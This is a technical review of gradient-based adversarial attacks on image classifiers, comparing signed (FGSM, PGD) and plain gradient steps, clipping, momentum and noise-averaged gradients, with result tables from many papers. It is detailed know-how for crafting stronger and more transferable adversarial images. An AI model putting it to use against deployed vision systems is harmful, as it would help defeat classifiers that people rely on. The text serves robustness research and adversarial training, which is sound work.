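PGD clips the change after every step, which discards information about how strongly earlier gradients pushed each pixel. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and two plain steps would move a pixel by +0.5 and then −0.15. Clipping cuts the first change to +0.1, and the second step takes it to −0.05, even though the two steps add up to +0.35. Signed steps lose less to clipping because they already leave out the sizes of the gradient's entries.

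Yang and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping an unclipped running total, h, and clipping only the copy that they feed to the network:

h ← h + α∇L(x + clip(h)).

Here α is the step size. The pixel in the example now has a total of 0.5 and then 0.35. Both exceed the limit of 0.1, so its clipped change stays at 0.1. After the last step, the attack returns clip(h). Yang and colleagues call this method raw gradient descent.

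The formula uses the gradient at the clipped image but applies it to the unclipped total. If the attacker instead differentiated through the clipping, every pixel beyond its limit would have a derivative of zero and could never return within it. Carlini and Wagner saw attacks get stuck in such flat spots when they put clipping inside the loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a similar technique, the straight-through estimator, which applies a function with no useful gradient when computing the network's output but treats that function as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient.

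Yang and colleagues compared the three kinds of step on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a per-pixel limit of 8/255 and seven steps:

| | Signed steps | Plain steps | Plain steps, unclipped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy after 1 step | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% |
| Robust accuracy after 4 steps | 44.89% | 45.58% | 43.97% |
| Robust accuracy after 7 steps | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |
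| Pixels at the limit after 7 steps | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| Average pixel change in step 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0116 | 0.0146 |
| Average pixel change in step 7 | 0.0032 | 0.0048 | 0.0017 |

After seven steps, the plain attack was 1.35 percentage points weaker than the signed attack, and it had left many pixels near their starting values. But the version with the unclipped total had far fewer pixels at the limit than the signed attack and still beat it, so pushing more pixels to the limit does not by itself make an attack stronger.

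The results after one step do not show that one plain step beats FGSM, because the researchers tuned the step sizes for the whole attack and the first signed step moved the average pixel by only about half the limit. The two plain attacks use the same formula for their first step, since both start from the unaltered image and have nothing to clip yet. Their results after this step can differ only because the researchers chose different step sizes. The attack that keeps an unclipped total apparently works best with larger steps, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

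The signed attack started from a random point and the other two from the original image, because each did best that way. The choice of starting point hardly affects the final comparison. Signed steps left a robust accuracy of 43.27% from the original image and 43.2% from a random start. Plain steps left 44.49% and 44.65%, respectively.

### Do larger moves make a stronger attack?

Yang and colleagues explain the strength of signed steps with a theorem about networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a squared-error loss. In simplified form, it states that

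rise in loss ≤ C × (size of the move) × (√old loss + √new loss),

where C depends on the network's weights. They conclude that signed steps gain more because they move the pixels further.

The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it gives only an upper limit on the gain. Although a small move cannot raise the loss much, the theorem does not guarantee that a large move will raise it at all. For example, a pixel that jumps from one limit to the other and back travels a long way but gains nothing, because it ends where it started.

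Yang and colleagues found that from the fourth step onwards, the plain attack moved the average pixel further than the signed attack did. But between the fourth and seventh steps, the plain attack lowered robust accuracy by only 1.0 point, compared with 1.7 for the signed attack. This is what we would expect if some pixels were jumping back and forth, although the researchers did not track individual pixels.

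### Larger limits and other networks

The disadvantage of plain steps usually grows with the limit. On another ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it was 1.3 points at 8/255 and 4.9 points at 16/255. Yang and colleagues made 19 such comparisons on networks trained to resist attack, with seven steps each. These six show the range of robust accuracies:

| Network and limit | Signed steps | Plain steps | Plain steps, unclipped total |
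|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 16/255 | 14.19% | 19.11% | 13.37% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28, 16/255 | 37.53% | 40.93% | 37.19% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50, 8/255 | 19.35% | 21.75% | 18.97% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18, 16/255 | 6.14% | 7.36% | 5.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28, 16/255 | 21.10% | 20.72% | 20.61% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 29.00% | 28.56% | 27.85% |

Ordinary plain steps beat signed steps in four of the 19 comparisons, three on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The margins were between 0.05 and 0.44 points, and the smallest was within the variation between repeated runs. With the unclipped total, plain steps beat signed steps in 17 comparisons and tied in the other two, but the margin was never more than 1.15 points.

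These networks all have unusually smooth loss surfaces because of their training. The transfer experiments provide some evidence about ordinary networks, since Yang and colleagues computed those attacks on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 and ten steps, signed steps fooled that network on 98.8% of images and plain steps on 79.0%. With the unclipped total, plain steps reached 98.2%.

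Both plain attacks used the same loss and the raw gradient, so small gradients and unequal curvature cannot by themselves explain the 20-point gap. Clipping seems to cause much of it. However, the unclipped total also sums the gradients from all previous steps, so their random fluctuations partly cancel. The experiment does not separate the effect of this averaging from the benefit of keeping the gradient's size.

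The researchers then tried the finished examples on other networks. On ImageNet, with a limit of 8/255, the success rates were:

| Target network | Signed steps | Plain steps | Plain steps, unclipped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ordinary training | 54.5% | 24.3% | 59.4% |
| VGG-19, ordinary training | 51.1% | 26.5% | 59.4% |
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 29.0% | 22.4% | 34.8% |
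| WideResNet-50, trained to resist attack | 12.1% | 12.6% | 12.8% |

Plain steps transferred poorly to ordinary networks, but they transferred slightly better than signed steps to the resistant one. At a limit of 16/255, their lead on resistant networks was clearer. Against a resistant ResNet-50, for example, they succeeded on 26.8% of images, compared with 22.0% for signed steps. The relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which signed steps discard, therefore seem to contain information that carries over to some networks.

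Yang and colleagues also used the two stronger attacks for adversarial training. In six tests on CIFAR-10, networks trained with the unclipped total had robust accuracy 1.7 to 16.8 points higher than those trained with signed steps. However, some of the signed-step baselines look weak. One ResNet reached only 29.3%, whereas Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had reported 50.0% in 2017 for a network trained and tested under the same limit, though with a different architecture and number of attack steps.

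### Plain descent with thousands of steps

Plain descent is not inherently weak. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples of equal quality with plain descent, momentum and Adam, although Adam was much faster. Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, which evens out large and small slopes. If unequal slopes had permanently trapped plain descent, its final results should have been worse than Adam's.

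Their attack had far more time than seven steps. It looked for the smallest Euclidean change that produced a chosen wrong label by minimising

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ),

where f becomes zero once the network gives that label. They searched for a good value of c in 20 rounds and in their tests ran Adam for 10,000 steps in each round. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps.

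Carlini and Wagner also avoided clipping with a change of variables. Instead of moving a pixel directly, they wrote its value v as

v = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and moved w. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so v stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and any optimiser can run without projection. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to w is the slope with respect to v multiplied by 2v(1 − v). This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.02 for one at 0.99. A nearly white pixel therefore moves slowly but never gets completely stuck, as it can when the clipping is inside the loss. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the formula they used in practice has a slightly larger scale than ½.

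The change of variables was not essential, however. With the best loss function tested and randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, the average Euclidean change was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with ordinary projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. These tests used Adam, and the projection only kept pixels between black and white, which left them much more room to change than a limit of 8/255 per pixel would.

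Athalye and colleagues likewise considered the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

Extra steps barely improved the plain attack when Yang and colleagues clipped it to a per-pixel limit of 16/255. They ran all three attacks for 5, 10 and 20 steps on the adversarially trained ResNet-18. The signed attack gradually caught up with the unclipped version, while the clipped plain attack remained the weakest of the three.

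## Why take the sign of the gradient?

A signed gradient step moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, regardless of how steeply the loss changes with that pixel. If the loss is linear and each pixel can change by at most a fixed amount, no other allowed step raises the loss more. If the limit is instead on the step's Euclidean length, the best step follows the gradient itself, without taking the sign.

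### The best step under each limit

On a straight surface, a change δ raises the loss by

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the input gradient. With a per-pixel limit, the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently, because moving one pixel takes nothing away from the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. The best change is therefore

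δ = ε·sign(g),

and it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

A Euclidean limit r gives all the pixels one shared budget, so moving one pixel further leaves less for the rest. The rise in loss equals ‖g‖·‖δ‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. This is largest when the change has the full length r and points along the gradient:

δ = r·g/‖g‖.

The loss then rises by r‖g‖, and the pixels with steep slopes take most of the budget.

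Suppose an image has 101 pixels, and the loss has a slope of 1 for one pixel and 0.1 for each of the other hundred. If no pixel may change by more than 1, the signed step changes every pixel by 1 and raises the loss by 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. A plain gradient step whose largest change is 1 changes the other hundred pixels by 0.1 each, so it raises the loss by 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2. If both steps instead have the same Euclidean length r, the plain step raises the loss by √2·r ≈ 1.41r and the signed step by 11r/√101 ≈ 1.09r.

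The surface is linear in both cases, so only the shape of the limit determines which step works better. If all 101 slopes had the same size, the two steps would be identical.

### Steepest ascent and Frank–Wolfe steps

The sign also does not depend on the gradient's overall scale, so one step size works for images whose gradients differ greatly in size, as long as the entries do not round to zero.

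The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the length of a step. The gradient gives the largest rise per unit of Euclidean length. If length is instead measured by the biggest change to any pixel, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient. Textbook steepest ascent also takes longer steps where the slope is steeper, but signed attacks usually use a fixed step size.

The Frank–Wolfe method, an older technique for optimising within a constrained set, also produces the sign of the gradient. At each step it approximates the loss as linear, finds the point in the allowed set that maximises this approximation, and moves part of the way there. Under a per-pixel limit, that point is the corner x + ε·sign(g), where x is the original image and g is the gradient at the current one. A full step to this corner from the original image is the same as FGSM.

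Signed steps and Frank–Wolfe steps differ in later steps. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a pixel has already changed by 0.06. If its slope is still positive, a signed step of 0.02 takes the change to 0.08, while a Frank–Wolfe step that covers a fifth of the distance to the corner takes it to 0.068. If the slope has turned negative, the signed step takes it to 0.04 and the Frank–Wolfe step to 0.028. Frank–Wolfe steps never need clipping, because they stay between the current point and a corner, which are both within the limit.

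### The reasons researchers gave

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced FGSM in 2014 as the exact way to maximize a linear approximation of the loss when the change to each pixel is limited. The paper gives two reasons for using it. The first is the hypothesis that networks are nearly linear, and the second is speed, since the attack needs only one backward pass and can therefore run inside a training loop.

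For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM makes the most damaging change allowed. On one such classifier, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also noted that the sign function has no useful derivative, because it is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Training on examples made with the signed gradient therefore cannot account for how the attack would change when the network's weights change. Steps along the scaled gradient avoid this problem, but training on them improved the network much less, and the researchers suspected that this was because such examples were easier to resist.

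Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size and clipped the change after each step. They called this the basic iterative method; later papers often call it I-FGSM. They presented it as a straightforward extension of FGSM and gave no separate reason for keeping the sign.

Each step changed a pixel by one brightness level, on a scale from 0 to 255. When the total change was limited to 16 levels, the attack took 20 steps, a number chosen to let pixels reach the limit without too much computation. A pixel that moved the wrong way more than twice would end short of the limit.

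They tested both attacks on Inception v3 with 50,000 ImageNet images. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy at a limit of 2 levels, but raising the limit to 32 barely lowered it further. The iterative attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM at limits below 48 levels.

The iterative method's examples were also more fragile than FGSM's. The researchers printed images that had fooled the network at a limit of 16 levels, then photographed the prints. The network correctly classified 60.0% of the photographed iterative examples, but only 5.1% of the FGSM ones.

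Later that year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured how well the attacks transferred. They also included a third attack from their earlier paper, which takes repeated signed steps towards the class that the network considers least likely. They computed the examples on one Inception v3 network at a limit of 16 levels, and found these error rates:

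| Network under attack | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same network | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| A separately trained copy | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Inception v4 | 45% | 42% | 27% |

Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of ImageNet images even without an attack, so the attack that always fooled the network it was computed on had little effect on the other networks. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network used to compute them.

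Repeated steps also exposed a weakness in adversarial training. A network trained on examples made with a single signed step towards the least likely class classified 73.9% of such examples correctly when pixel changes were limited to 16 levels. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% when the attack took many steps towards that class.

Mądry and colleagues then used the same update in 2017, but started from a random point within the limit:

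xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here α is the step size. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

They described the signed update as a gradient step in the ℓ∞ norm, which is steepest ascent when the size of a step is measured by its largest pixel change. They chose it for the practical reason that "this makes the choice of the step size simpler". The choice is simpler because the sign of the gradient doesn't depend on the gradient's scale.

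None of these four papers gives oscillation as a reason for taking the sign. The PGD paper comes closest to the common account. Mądry and colleagues wrote that some earlier researchers had considered the maximisation intractable because the loss is so far from concave, and had therefore replaced it with a linear problem, which leads to FGSM. They attributed this reasoning to two other papers on adversarial training, whereas the inventors of FGSM had argued almost the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear. In Mądry and colleagues' own experiments, the loss rose fairly consistently and soon levelled off.

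In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether earlier researchers had taken the sign of the gradient to get around the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy loss. They pointed out that taking the sign would not help once the gradient rounds to zero.

### What the sign discards

Taking the sign turns the step away from the gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, calculated the angle θ between the two directions for a gradient with D non-zero entries:

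cos θ = (|g₁| + … + |g_D|) / (√D·‖g‖).

For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign vector is (1, 1), and the angle between the two is 33.7°. If the entries of a long gradient follow a bell curve, the angle is about 37° and its cosine about 0.80. On a linear loss surface, a signed step would then raise the loss about 80% as much as a step of the same Euclidean length along the gradient.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that an attack with plain steps of this length raises the loss at least as much as a signed attack, as long as it needs no clipping. That condition matters, as the 101-pixel example shows. Let both attacks take ten steps with a per-pixel limit of 1. The signed attack moves each pixel by 0.1 per step, and the plain attack takes steps of the same Euclidean length:

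| Total rise in loss | Signed steps | Plain steps |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| After 2 steps | 2.20 | 2.42 |
| After 3 steps | 3.30 | 3.13 |
| After 10 steps | 11.00 | 8.11 |

The steep pixel reaches its limit on the second plain step, and clipping then stops it from moving further. The other pixels end 29% short of their limit. On a straight surface, the better direction therefore helps only at the start.

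The sign also amplifies entries close to zero. A pixel with a slope of 0.000001 moves as far as one with a slope of 1, even if its slope is only a fluctuation. If the slopes of the hundred shallow pixels in the example average out to zero over the length of the step, the signed and plain steps now both gain 1 when the largest change is set to 1. Under a per-pixel limit, moving those hundred pixels therefore does not reduce the signed step's gain. At equal Euclidean length r, however, the plain step gains 0.71r and the signed step only 0.10r.

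Taking the sign of the gradient can also make fixed-size steps oscillate around a maximum inside the allowed set, even when the loss surface is smooth. Suppose the loss falls by ½a² when one pixel is offset from the peak by a. Starting at a = 0.05, signed steps of 0.1 move the pixel back and forth between 0.05 and −0.05. Steps proportional to the gradient, with a step size of 0.5, halve the offset each time.

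Cheng and colleagues illustrated their argument with a similar peak in two dimensions, which the signed attack circled without reaching. How much this overshooting matters in practice depends on how many pixels have their best value inside the limit. If the slope keeps pushing a pixel outwards, clipping holds it at the limit, so it cannot overshoot. In the seven-step test by Yang and colleagues, most pixels were at their limit when the signed attack ended.

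### Comparisons between signed and plain steps

Experiments that compare the two kinds of step have to decide what to hold equal, and the winner often depends on that choice.

In 2020, Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa, in *The Role of ‘Sign’ and ‘Direction’ of Gradient*, compared one-step attacks that add either ε·sign(g) or ε·g to the image. Accuracy under attack was:

| Network and dataset | No attack | Signed, ε = 0.05 | Plain, ε = 0.05 | Signed, ε = 0.30 | Plain, ε = 0.30 |
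|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.54% | 0.20% | 42.70% | 0.00% | 26.39% |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.23% | 84.58% | 96.95% | 7.30% | 95.18% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.43% | 1.94% | 4.00% | 3.15% | 3.01% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.35% | 95.98% | 98.10% | 5.99% | 73.65% |

Agarwal and colleagues favoured the plain version because its changes were invisible, while the signed changes became noticeable at high ε. But at the same ε, the signed attack changes every pixel by ε, while the plain attack changes each pixel by ε times the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel, which may be a thousand times less. The table is therefore weak evidence of which direction is better. The plain attack may have succeeded against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only because that network had steeper slopes.

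Ozbulak and colleagues showed that whether plain or signed steps reach the target sooner depends on how the steps are scaled. They attacked a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, chose a wrong class for each, and counted the steps until the network predicted that class. With the same multiplier for both attacks, the plain attack took 114 steps on average and the signed attack took 80. When they rescaled every step so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total, the plain attack took 55 steps and the signed attack took 116.

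The second comparison is fairer, but it also favours plain steps, because concentrating the changes on a few steep pixels works better when their sum is limited. In the 101-pixel example, a plain step gains 0.18 per unit of total change and a signed step 0.11. If the surface were straight and the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, a signed attack would need about 1.6 times as many steps as a plain one. Ozbulak and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.1, so this way of counting could explain much of the difference. They also found that the largest change to any pixel was much smaller in the signed attack, as the derivation predicts.

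Cheng and colleagues held the Euclidean length of each step equal and tested transfer. They computed attacks on Inception v3 with a per-pixel limit of 16/255 and ten steps, using 1,000 images. One version of their method gives each plain step the same length as a signed step before clipping, and the other uses a tuned length. The success rates were:

| Target network | Signed steps | Plain steps, same length | Plain steps, tuned length |
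|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 29.4% | 41.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2% | 28.1% | 36.5% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 12.1% | 18.9% | 18.5% |

All three attacks succeeded every time on Inception v3 itself, so the plain steps improved only transfer. When both attacks also used momentum, the tuned version's average lead on ordinary networks shrank from 18.7 points to 3.3.

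Part of that lead probably comes from longer steps. On ordinary networks, the tuned version scales the gradient so that about 55% of the input values would move at least as far as in a signed step. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the step is about 1.7 times as long as a signed step before clipping. Cheng and colleagues also tuned this setting on the networks they later used as targets, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the tuned version works.

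The signed attack was also handicapped by its step size. Each of its ten steps was a tenth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel could change by the full limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

The transfer experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their clipped plain steps did much worse than signed steps against ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues did not rescale each gradient to the length of a signed step, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the surrogate networks and step sizes also differed.

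In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on one-step examples made with the plain gradient. One version scaled the gradient to a Euclidean length of ε, and the other scaled it so that its largest entry was ε. The resulting networks classified 22.5% and 25.0% of images correctly under a signed attack at 16 levels. A network trained on signed steps towards the least likely class reached 72.2%, although under a different signed attack. The result is again hard to interpret because the training steps differed in size. Across Inception v3's 268,203 input values, a plain step of Euclidean length 16 changes a typical value by about 0.03 levels, while a signed step changes every value by 16.

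Signed changes also have a pattern that networks can learn to recognise. Ozbulak and colleagues trained networks to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. AlexNet was right 92% of the time for signed attacks and 59% for plain ones. The figures for the much deeper ResNet-152 were 99% and 95%.

A related problem can make FGSM overestimate robustness. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and found that it classified 87.0% of them correctly, compared with 76.6% of unaltered images. They concluded that the network had learned to infer the correct label from the change to the image, an effect they called label leaking. They attributed it to one-step attacks that use the true label, which change images in a simple, predictable way. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks.

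### Recent work for and against the sign

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) agrees with the critics, describing raw gradient descent as a more effective use of the gradient and consistently better than PGD. However, its formula clips the image after every step, and that version usually did worse than signed steps in tests by Yang and colleagues. The method Yang and colleagues recommended keeps a running total of the steps without clipping it.

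Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, still call signed attacks the de facto standard, but argue that their step sizes make them unstable. Since sign(g) equals g/|g|, a signed step is a plain step with a separate step size for each pixel:

α·sign(gᵢ) = (α/|gᵢ|)·gᵢ.

As a pixel approaches a maximum, its slope shrinks towards zero, so its effective step size, α/|gᵢ|, grows when it should shrink. If the slope falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the effective step size becomes 100 times larger.

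In a transfer test from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, the success rate of I-FGSM fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20. Tao and colleagues attribute the fall to overshooting or oscillation, but the test does not establish this, because transfer can also decline when an attack overfits to its surrogate, as Kurakin and colleagues had suggested. In another test by Tao and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.7% of images after ten steps. And if the step size α was the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps, as elsewhere in their paper, the 20-step attack took steps a tenth the size of those in the two-step attack, which should have reduced overshooting.

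Their remedy lets each pixel's effective step size fall but never rise. It divides the pixel's accumulated gradient by the largest absolute value it has reached so far, or by 1 if that value is below 1. A pixel whose slope weakens therefore moves in smaller steps, as it would in a plain attack.

Adding this rule to a signed attack with momentum raised transfer success from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16. The rule also raised one transfer attack's success rate from 36.0% to 42.3% against models that match pictures with captions. But with a stronger baseline attack, it lowered success against the vision transformer ViT-B from 65.3% to 58.7%. Tao and colleagues also multiplied the step size by a tuned factor between 2 and 4, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the decaying steps.

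They proved that the attack converges if the loss is concave throughout the allowed set. ReLU networks do not generally meet this condition, because their cross-entropy loss is convex within each linear region. They justify the assumption by noting that adversarial examples lie close to the original image and have a higher loss. But this can also be true when the loss is convex.

The sign has a different advantage when the attacker cannot compute gradients. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the class that the network chooses and must work out a useful direction from many trial images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tries to find the gradient's sign but not its magnitudes. Its theory assumes that the image divides into contiguous blocks of pixels, with slopes of the same sign within each block, and its measurements show such blocks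 in practice.

Agarwal and colleagues had described the sign pattern as random noise, but any regularity in it saves the attacker work. An image with 268,203 input values has 268,203 unknown signs. If the signs agreed in blocks of 100 values, the attacker would have to find only about 2,700. Every image meets the assumption that signs agree within blocks, because a block can be a single pixel, so the benefit depends on the size of the blocks.

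## How do iterative attacks control oscillation?

An iterative attack that steps along the sign of the gradient can move a pixel back and forth for two reasons. The gradient may change sign between neighbouring points because the loss surface is rough, or a fixed step may be long enough to jump over a smooth peak. Momentum and gradient averaging steady the direction by combining several gradients, while step-size control shortens the steps once the loss stops rising.

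### Momentum

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) took the basic iterative method, I-FGSM, and replaced the current gradient with a running total:

g ← μ·g + ∇L(x)/‖∇L(x)‖₁

x ← clip(x + α·sign(g)).

The total g starts at zero. At each step, the attack multiplies g by the decay factor μ and adds the new gradient, divided by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, ‖∇L(x)‖₁. This division gives every new gradient the same weight, however steep the surface is at that point. With μ = 0 the attack is the same as I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 g is the sum of all the normalized gradients so far.

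Suppose that one pixel's scaled slope alternates between 3 and −2. I-FGSM moves the pixel by the sign of each slope, so over four steps it goes up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. Momentum uses the sign of a running total instead. With a decay factor of μ = 1, the total is 3, 1, 4, 2, so the pixel moves up every time. A decay factor of 0.5 is too small here, because the total (3, −0.5, 2.75, −0.625) still changes sign at every step.

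Dong and colleagues used momentum with the aim of "stabilizing update directions and escaping from poor local maxima". Unlike the inventors of FGSM and PGD, they cited unsteady steps as a reason for their design. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, also describes momentum as a way to prevent strongly oscillating updates.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a per-pixel limit of 16 levels, ten steps and μ = 1. The examples came from Inception v3 and had these success rates:

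| Target network | FGSM | I-FGSM | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM transferred less and less well, while the momentum attack kept a high success rate. Transfer was best with μ close to 1.

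If the gradients at successive points were unrelated, momentum should weaken the attack, because the old gradients would carry no information about the slope at the current point and would only dilute the newest gradient. The sum of ten unrelated gradients of equal length has a cosine of 1/√10 = 0.32 with the newest one. A small plain step along the sum would therefore raise the loss only 32% as much as an equally long step along the newest gradient.

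Momentum helps when the gradients share a steady component. In the earlier example, each gradient was a steady part plus an unrelated fluctuation three times as long. A single gradient has a cosine of 0.32 with the steady part, but the sum of ten has a cosine of 0.73. The success of momentum is therefore evidence against completely shattered gradients in trained networks. The results on Inception v3 itself are less informative because I-FGSM already fooled it on every image.

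Dong and colleagues also found that the cosine between successive steps was higher with momentum. This would happen on almost any surface, because two successive running totals of the gradients share every term except the newest. Even if the gradients were unrelated, the ninth and tenth totals would have a cosine of 0.95 before the attack takes their signs.

They offered a second explanation for the better transfer that doesn't involve local maxima. After ten steps of a tenth of the limit each, a pixel that moves up or down at random is typically about a third of the way to its limit. Steadier steps therefore produce a larger total change under the same limit, and a larger change may transfer better.

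Momentum also helps when the attack doesn't take signs. With a Euclidean limit, each step follows the running total of gradients, scaled to a fixed length. Dong and colleagues tested this by attacking several networks at once, averaging their logits, and then trying the examples on a network they had left out. When that network was ResNet-152, momentum raised the success rate from 44.7% to 81.4%. So momentum does more than correct errors caused by taking signs, although steadier steps also lead to a larger total change under a Euclidean limit.

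### Averaging over nearby points

Momentum combines gradients from points that the attack has already visited. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, instead averaged gradients at random points around the current image:

G = (∇L(x + ξ₁) + … + ∇L(x + ξₘ))/m

x ← clip(x + α·sign(G)).

Each ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. With enough samples, G is the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at x is the average of L over noisy copies of x. The idea came from work on shattered gradients and from SmoothGrad, which had averaged sensitivity maps in the same way.

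The earlier function f(t) = t + 0.01 sin(1000t), with slope 1 + 10 cos(1000t), shows what averaging does to ripples. Averaged over the noise, the slope becomes

1 + 10·e^(−(1000σ)²/2)·cos(1000t).

With σ = 0.003, the exponential factor is 0.011, so the swing falls from 10 to about 0.11. The averaged slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11, so it always has the right sign. With σ = 0.001, the swing falls only to 6.1, and the averaged slope is still negative at many points. The noise has to be wide enough to cover a good part of the ripple's period, which is 0.0063 here.

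A real attack can use only a limited number of samples. With 20 samples and σ = 0.003, the estimated slope of f is typically off by about 1.6, so it has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time, compared with 47% for a single gradient. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is 0.22 and the sign is almost never wrong.

If the noise is too wide, the smoothed loss no longer resembles the original. In one-step attacks, Wu and colleagues found that the best noise standard deviation was about 15 brightness levels for examples from ResNet-18 and 20 for examples from DenseNet-161.

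To compare repeated attacks fairly, they gave each one 100 gradients per image and a per-pixel limit of 15 levels. The ordinary signed attack took 100 steps of one level. The averaging attack took five steps of five levels and used 20 samples for each. The success rates on ImageNet were:

| Surrogate and target | Ordinary attack | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
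| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| ResNet-34 to DenseNet-121 | 51.5% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-19 to VGG-13 | 92.0% | 96.1% |

The two attacks also differed in the number and size of their steps, but this probably explains little of the gap. In another experiment, an ordinary attack with five steps of five levels each succeeded on 58.7% of images when transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and on 15.9% in the opposite direction. Both rates are lower than those for 100 short steps, though the images were a different random sample.

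Wu and colleagues also compared averaging with momentum, using five steps for each. Attacks built on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-13 succeeded on 68.7% of images with momentum, 80.3% with averaging, and 86.7% with both. Averaging did better than momentum but used 20 times as many gradients.

### A smoother path or a shared direction?

Wu and colleagues concluded that local oscillation of the loss surface harms transfer. However, averaging gradients could help either by leading the attack along a smoother path to a higher maximum on the surrogate, or by picking out a direction that also works on other networks, even if it is no better on the surrogate.

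Their one-step attacks support the second explanation. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10 levels, FGSM attacks computed on ResNet-20 had a 71.6% success rate against a DenseNet, and averaging over 100 points raised it to 90.0%. A single step cannot oscillate, so the improvement must come from the direction of the step.

They also compared the surrogate's averaged gradient with the target's ordinary gradient on 5,000 ImageNet images. The cosine between the gradients rose steadily with the number of samples, for a similar pair of networks (VGG-13 and VGG-16) and a dissimilar pair (DenseNet-121 and VGG-13).

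The most informative experiment covers only one image. Wu and colleagues split ResNet-34's gradient into a part along the averaged gradient, estimated from 1,000 samples, and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small move in either direction made ResNet-34 misclassify the image. A small move along the averaged gradient also made DenseNet-121 misclassify it, but even a large move along the remainder did not. The remainder was still a useful direction for attacking ResNet-34, because the effect of a mere ripple in the loss should have cancelled out over the length of the move.

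The width of the noise also makes it hard to attribute the improvement to smoothing out ripples alone. With σ at 15 levels, the random points differ from the current image by about as much as the largest allowed perturbation. Averaging over such a wide region smooths out gradual curvature as well as fast oscillation.

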